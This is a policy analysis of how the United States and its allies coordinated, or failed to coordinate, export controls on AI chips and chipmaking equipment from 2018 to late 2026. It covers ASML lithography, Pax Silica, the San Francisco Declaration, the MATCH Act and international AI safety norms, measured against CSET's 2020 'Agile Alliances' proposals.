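The United States began pressing the Dutch to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment before CSET published anything on the subject. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. The Trump administration lobbied against the sale and showed Dutch officials intelligence on what China might do with the technology. The government let the licence lapse, and Reuters reported the campaign in January 2020, a month before "Agile Alliances" came out. Quiet diplomacy had therefore already secured the most important control at the most important chokepoint.

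The older immersion machines were harder to restrict because they brought ASML far more business in China, and customers used them for ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. By the summer of 2022 American officials were also asking the Dutch to stop these sales, without success.

The United States then acted alone. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the government has considered public comments. It required licences for sending powerful AI chips to China and American equipment to advanced Chinese chip factories. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping those factories, so American firms had to withdraw engineers. The chip restrictions also bound foreign manufacturers that used American technology. "Agile Alliances" had proposed agreeing with Taiwan and South Korea on terms for chip sales, but the Biden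 administration set the terms itself and applied them to everybody.

The aim had also changed. The commission had wanted to keep the United States two generations ahead of China in chips. In a September 2022 speech quoted by JD Supra, Sullivan rejected the old policy of staying "only a couple of generations ahead" and said the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Allies had less reason to share this goal than the narrower goal of keeping certain machines out of military supply chains.

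The rule did not cover lithography machines made in the Netherlands and Japan, so the administration still needed both governments. Three weeks after the announcement, Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of the controls, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that he expected an agreement with allies soon. The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 but published no text. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal Are Hiding in Plain Sight*, the allies wanted secrecy, and respecting that wish helped the administration get the deal. The Dutch might never announce some changes, such as a switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Outsiders therefore could not easily check whether the allies had adopted the commission's main recommendation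 on chips.

Japan's new rules took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment. The Dutch rules followed in September and covered the more advanced immersion machines. Both required licences for exports to a wide range of countries, without naming China. They were narrower than the American rules because Dutch and Japanese law gave officials fewer powers. Neither country had an equivalent of the American limits on the work citizens may do for foreign factories, so ASML and Japanese firms could keep servicing machines in China that American engineers were no longer allowed to work on.

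Washington tried to close such gaps one at a time. In October 2023 it extended its own rules to some older ASML machines that contained American parts, and in September 2024 the Dutch took over licensing them. In December 2024 the Commerce Department brought much more foreign-made equipment under American control, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The Dutch were also prepared to limit ASML's servicing work in China under an informal understanding, but dropped it after the American election in November 2024.

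### Was it a mistake to go first?

There is a good case for what the Biden administration did. Long negotiations give China time to stockpile. Months of asking had produced no Dutch restriction on immersion machines, but the January understanding came less than four months after the American controls. The United States showed it was serious by accepting losses for its own firms first, and the threat of extraterritorial rules gave allies a reason to prefer rules of their own. The controls also covered the other equipment that American firms dominate, which had been Khan's fallback, so they would have done some damage to Chinese chipmaking even without allied help.

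The case against is that nearly a year passed between the American rule and the Dutch one, and Chinese factories used that time to buy chipmaking tools. According to Space War's report on an investigation by a House of Representatives committee, China's share of ASML's sales of advanced immersion machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. ASML attributed part of its growth in China to a backlog of earlier orders, so the delay does not explain the whole increase. But as CSET's researchers had warned, the United States gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry while the best tools for doing so were still for sale.

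In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP was still asking for full Dutch and Japanese alignment more than two years after the deal. Ball (2025), a former White House adviser on AI, told Congress that the American controls were sound but that the country had "struggled to harmonize" them with allies, and that immersion lithography was perhaps the best example. Fedasiuk, who co-wrote the 2020 plan, returned to the problem with Torres in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). They found that the controls had kept the most advanced equipment out of China, but judged that several hundred older machines would almost certainly let Chinese firms print millions of high-end processor dies that year.

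On balance, the evidence supports CSET's view that equipment controls need allies, but it is less conclusive about its view that allies must agree beforehand. Nobody knows whether the Dutch would have signed in 2022 if Washington had waited, and the talks up to that point were not encouraging. The more avoidable mistake was to restrict chips so broadly before deciding what to do about immersion machines and their maintenance, which Washington could have planned for even while acting before its allies.

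### Standards, defence and safety testing

Cooperation was easier where it cost companies little, as the survey of officials had suggested. The Global Partnership on AI, led by France and Canada, started in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including the United States. It ran expert working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and merged with the OECD's AI programme in 2024. In September 2020 the Pentagon brought together thirteen countries in an AI Partnership for Defense to exchange views on ethics and military cooperation. "Agile Alliances" had proposed more, including shared benchmarks and jointly written software.

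The US-EU Trade and Technology Council came closer to the standing platform that "Agile Alliances" proposed as its ninth initiative. It met six times between September 2021 and April 2024. It produced a joint roadmap for assessing AI risks, a shared list of AI definitions, and an early warning system for chip shortages. These are useful, but they did not commit either side to common rules. The EU passed its binding AI Act in 2024, while Congress passed no comparable law.

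Safety testing started from nothing and progressed furthest. After a summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and other countries copied them. In November 2024 an international network of ten members (nine countries and the EU) held its first meeting in San Francisco. Members had already tried a joint test of one model to see whether different institutes would get comparable results. "Agile Alliances" had called for common testing methods. Experts from China would have taken part under its proposal, but China was not a member of the network.

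### Chips for Peace

Allies had developed AI safety policy and export controls separately. Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed combining them in *Chips for Peace*, an essay that *Lawfare* published in July 2024. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under safeguards against its military use. Like Khan, O'Keefe starts from allied control of the chip supply chain. Member states would commit to regulating the most capable AI systems at home and to sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, including with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to using export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

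O'Keefe's proposal fixes a weakness in the CSET plan, which gave outsiders few reasons to accept another group's chip monopoly. A country that followed the safety rules could expect something in return. A coalition that controls the chips can punish outsiders who ignore the rules, but it is less clear who would enforce them against members such as the United States.

An older objection also applies to any plan for winning an AI race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that competition between countries encourages developers to cut corners on safety and increases the risk of conflict. They thought even talking about a race could do harm by making cooperation on safety harder.

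*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model that helps to show when this objection applies to an alliance. Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. The teams also have a degree of enmity, which measures how much worse it is for them if a rival wins than if they do. With no enmity, every team chooses complete safety. As enmity grows, teams take more risks to avoid losing. Extra teams usually add to the danger, while large differences in skill reduce it, because a team that is far ahead can be careful and still win.

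An alliance against China has mixed effects on these factors. Pooling the allies' work reduces the number of teams, and export controls that hold China back give the leader more room for caution. But the same controls are likely to increase enmity, and may persuade Chinese developers that they cannot risk being careful. O'Keefe's proposal therefore depends on keeping a comfortable lead and on the leader using some of it for safety. Controls that provoke a rival without slowing it much would give the worst result in the model, and by 2024 the sales of immersion machines were a reason to worry that this was happening.

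## Alliance policy since January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Commerce Department rule meant to bring the whole world under one system of chip controls. It divided countries into three tiers. Companies from the United States and eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo had almost no chance of a licence. Every other country had a national limit equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027, which its government could double by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

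The rule put twelve of the fifteen countries on CSET's partner lists in its top tier. It left out India, Israel and Singapore, although "Agile Alliances" had listed Israel and Singapore among its six best partners on chips. The rule also split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen below it, and the European Commission objected. It offered better access in return for tighter security, an idea similar to the "AI economic zones" in the 2020 plan. But it used one ranking for every purpose, whereas the plan had proposed different partners for different tasks.

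The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said that second-tier status would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. The administration then negotiated with countries individually, and announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that same week. Withdrawing the rule freed second-tier countries from the limit but also took away top-tier countries' written assurance of supply.

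### Selling chips while asking allies not to sell machines

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China, keeping its performance just low enough to escape American export limits. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for the chip, which stopped sales. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

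One argument against these deals is that they could make allies less willing to keep their own controls. Washington had asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to give up sales of chipmaking machines because the machines would strengthen China's military. If the United States lifts its own controls in exchange for magnets or money, an ally may conclude that the controls were never essential to security and ask for something in return too. It may also fear that the United States will trade away its own controls after the ally has given up the business. Yet in the same month as the H20 decision, the White House's AI Action Plan urged allies to follow American controls and not to replace the lost American sales with their own. It recommended tariffs and extraterritorial rules against allies that made such sales.

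Lutnick defended the sales by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The third CSET initiative had a similar aim, to keep China importing its AI chips. But Khan and Flynn had wanted the allies to cut off chipmaking equipment first, and in 2025 China could still buy many of the machines. Within weeks of the H20 decision, Chinese regulators were discouraging firms from buying the chip.

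It is plausible that the H20 decision made allies less willing to adopt or keep export controls, but there is little direct evidence that Washington lost any allied control because of it. The Dutch had dropped their informal understanding on servicing after the American election, months before the sale.

### Pax Silica

The administration's own alliance project focused more on supply than on restrictions. On 12 December 2025 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, and representatives of six other governments signed a declaration launching Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the six as Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026.

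The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and does not commit its signers to anything specific. They support joint work on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and investment security, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also favour cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves each country with its own export controls. They object to dumping and overcapacity, standard complaints about China, but the text does not name China. It also does not mention democracy or human rights.

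Pax Silica's clearest break with the "democratic way of AI" was admitting Qatar and the Emirates within weeks. The 2020 study had considered both countries but put neither on any of its lists. Helberg explained the partnership in economic terms. He compared it with the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states in Trump's first term, and wrote that "shared supply chains builds shared economic security", as Jewish Insider reported in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Partners were now judged by what they could supply, which was roughly half of what CSET had asked of them.

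Five of CSET's six optimal chip partners were nevertheless full participants, and the sixth, Taiwan, was a guest. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists the seven signers, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the first participants, and Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD as guests.

The overlap between the two lists is poor evidence that anyone at the State Department had used the CSET ranking. Any official listing the sources of advanced chips and chipmaking machines would have started with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Israel and Singapore are less obvious, but both have large chip industries and close ties with Washington. An unexpected country on both lists, with no other explanation for its inclusion, would be better evidence of influence.

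Taiwan's lower status also has little to do with its industry. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, which makes it awkward for them to sign documents beside it. According to Focus Taiwan, Helberg denied that Washington had sidelined the island and said it took part in the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that American and Taiwanese representatives signed a separate statement in January 2026 endorsing the declaration's principles.

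Pax Silica grew quickly. The State Department held a second summit in June 2026, and the European Commission signed the declaration for the EU on June 25. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August, and 35 countries supporting a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

Growth on this scale was easy because joining required little of members. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the main criticisms of the partnership: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. Canada's absence is striking because the 2020 study included it on six of its ten lists.

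### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 a smaller group of ten countries went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). The signers were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). There were still ten signers on 3 December.

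The declaration is meant to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, so it comes closer than its predecessor to CSET's "defend" proposals. It sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of strategic technologies and critical infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The groups could produce the shared data and common risk criteria that Imbrie and colleagues wanted, depending on the officials each government assigns to them.

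Funding is also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises the question of how Washington will finance and monitor them. Together they amount to more than the 2020 plan offered, but a single advanced chip factory costs well over $10 billion.

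The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign the one Pax Silica text that is mainly about protecting technology. Their absences are the most important because they are the two countries whose refusal to sell would hurt China's chip industry most. No other EU member signed the text either. By then the Dutch government was fighting a bill in Congress that would take away its power to decide whether to sell Dutch chipmaking machines to China.

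### The MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. Both bills are meant to close the gaps that remained after the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023.

The House bill covers chipmaking equipment that no "country of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia) makes in large volumes and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. CSET's country scores included no such direct test for a chokepoint. The bill also covers some equipment by name, including all deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, regardless of their precision. The Dutch rules of 2023 covered only the more advanced ones.

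Factories matter as well as machines. The bill covers plants in China that make advanced chips, and any plant belonging to Huawei, certain other Chinese chipmakers or Chinese equipment makers. It spares existing plants that foreign companies own and run. The definition of servicing is very broad and takes in installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Once the bill became law, the process would run as follows:

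1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State departments would list the equipment and factories covered.
2. Meanwhile, they would ask allied supplier countries to refuse licences for that equipment throughout China, and for all exports and servicing at the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, they would either certify to Congress that every supplier country had done so or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was already taking verifiable steps.
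4. For each country named, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's machines, either by claiming jurisdiction over them or by restricting the American parts inside them. It would also forbid servicing at the listed factories.
5. If the ally later adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

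The fourth step relies on the foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Under the bill, any controlled American content in a machine is enough to bring it under that authority. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron rely on some American technology, and if they defied the rule, the US government could fine them, seize their assets or cut them off from that technology. Cutting them off would be hard, because American chipmakers also need ASML's machines.

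The sponsors defend the bill on security and commercial grounds. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says the existing controls are a patchwork aimed at particular companies, and that Beijing evades them through front companies. It adds that American restrictions are stricter than allies' and so put "American companies last". The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) quotes a supporter who wants alignment "through diplomacy if possible, but unilaterally if necessary". Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate of what the older machines let Chinese firms produce supports the security argument. The commercial argument is also true, but it gives allies a reason to suspect that Washington wants to protect its own equipment makers.

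In June 2026 Baumgartner filed a milder version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which therefore attracts measures that might fail alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) changed several terms:

| | Bill, April 2026 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first list | 60 days | 90 days, after consulting allies |
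| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Treatment of export licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Certification to Congress | No provision for secrecy | May be confidential |

The option of secrecy could matter more than the extra three months. The Dutch and Japanese had wanted to keep the 2023 understanding quiet, and a government can concede more easily if it does not have to announce it. But the amendment also bars any extension that would harm American companies' technology leadership relative to allied companies.

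By November the dispute was public. The Dutch foreign ministry, which holds that each country sets its own export rules, told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China had supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue the year before. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. Stanciuc also writes that the bill had gained support in Washington after press reports linked Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

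As a vote in Congress approached, the Dutch government gave one of its strongest warnings yet about the MATCH Act, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act as Dutch Parliament rallies* (2026). Dutch members of parliament then wrote to American lawmakers that the bill could undermine the lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On 5 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress, amid growing concern elsewhere in Europe. The bill had not become law.

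Dassen has an obvious interest in making the argument about Chinese rivals, though CSET's researchers had made a similar one about chips. The argument is weaker for lithography, because China was already trying to build its own machines while it imported ASML's, and those machines are much harder to replace than most chips. The objection about jurisdiction is stronger, because it would apply even if the Dutch and US governments agreed about every machine.

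"Agile Alliances" proposed, as its third initiative, joint controls with the Netherlands and Japan as partners. The MATCH Act would pursue the same aim with or without their consent. The bill allows a period for diplomacy, after which the same restrictions would apply whether or not the two countries agreed. This may well work, since the threat of American rules helped produce the 2023 controls. A statute would also make the American position somewhat more credible, because a president cannot trade it away as easily as a licensing decision. But the Dutch would have good reason to help ASML replace its American parts, which would weaken future American threats.

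### Dependence seen from the other side

*Agile Alliances* treated dependence mainly as a problem for the United States when it relies on allies. Allies that rely on American AI face the same problem with the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let the company restore them on 1 July (*Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

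For nearly three weeks, a US government decision kept two of the best available models from customers in allied countries. Companies cannot stockpile a model that runs on somebody else's servers, as they can chips. Whatever the security reasons for the withdrawal, it showed that the US government could cut off a service abroad very quickly.

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration during this period, thirteen days after the withdrawal. The declaration offers trusted partners the prospect of access to the full range of AI technology. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) does not mention the Anthropic models. It presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's own "tech sovereignty" and notes that the Commission had just adopted a package of laws on that subject, including a second Chips Act. The EU was thus joining the American supply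 chain while trying to reduce its dependence on it.

The June controls cannot have caused that policy, because it was already under way. CNAS (2025) had warned the previous July that American allies were becoming more interested in computing power from other suppliers. The controls did give supporters of European independence a concrete example, and the MATCH Act may give them another.

### Norms without Washington

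In CSET's 2019 survey, agreeing on norms had seemed easier than other kinds of cooperation. The ninth initiative assumed that the United States would lead. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined to. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration also closed USAID, the aid agency whose work with universities had been a model for the tenth initiative.

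On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

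American companies therefore joined a set of allied norms that their own government stayed out of. This may have some value, because the companies can carry out tests and report incidents without the US government's permission. But it is still far from the common market with shared certification that CSET had imagined. Access to American customers would have been much of that market's appeal. France and Canada did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and its nine partners signed the same month.
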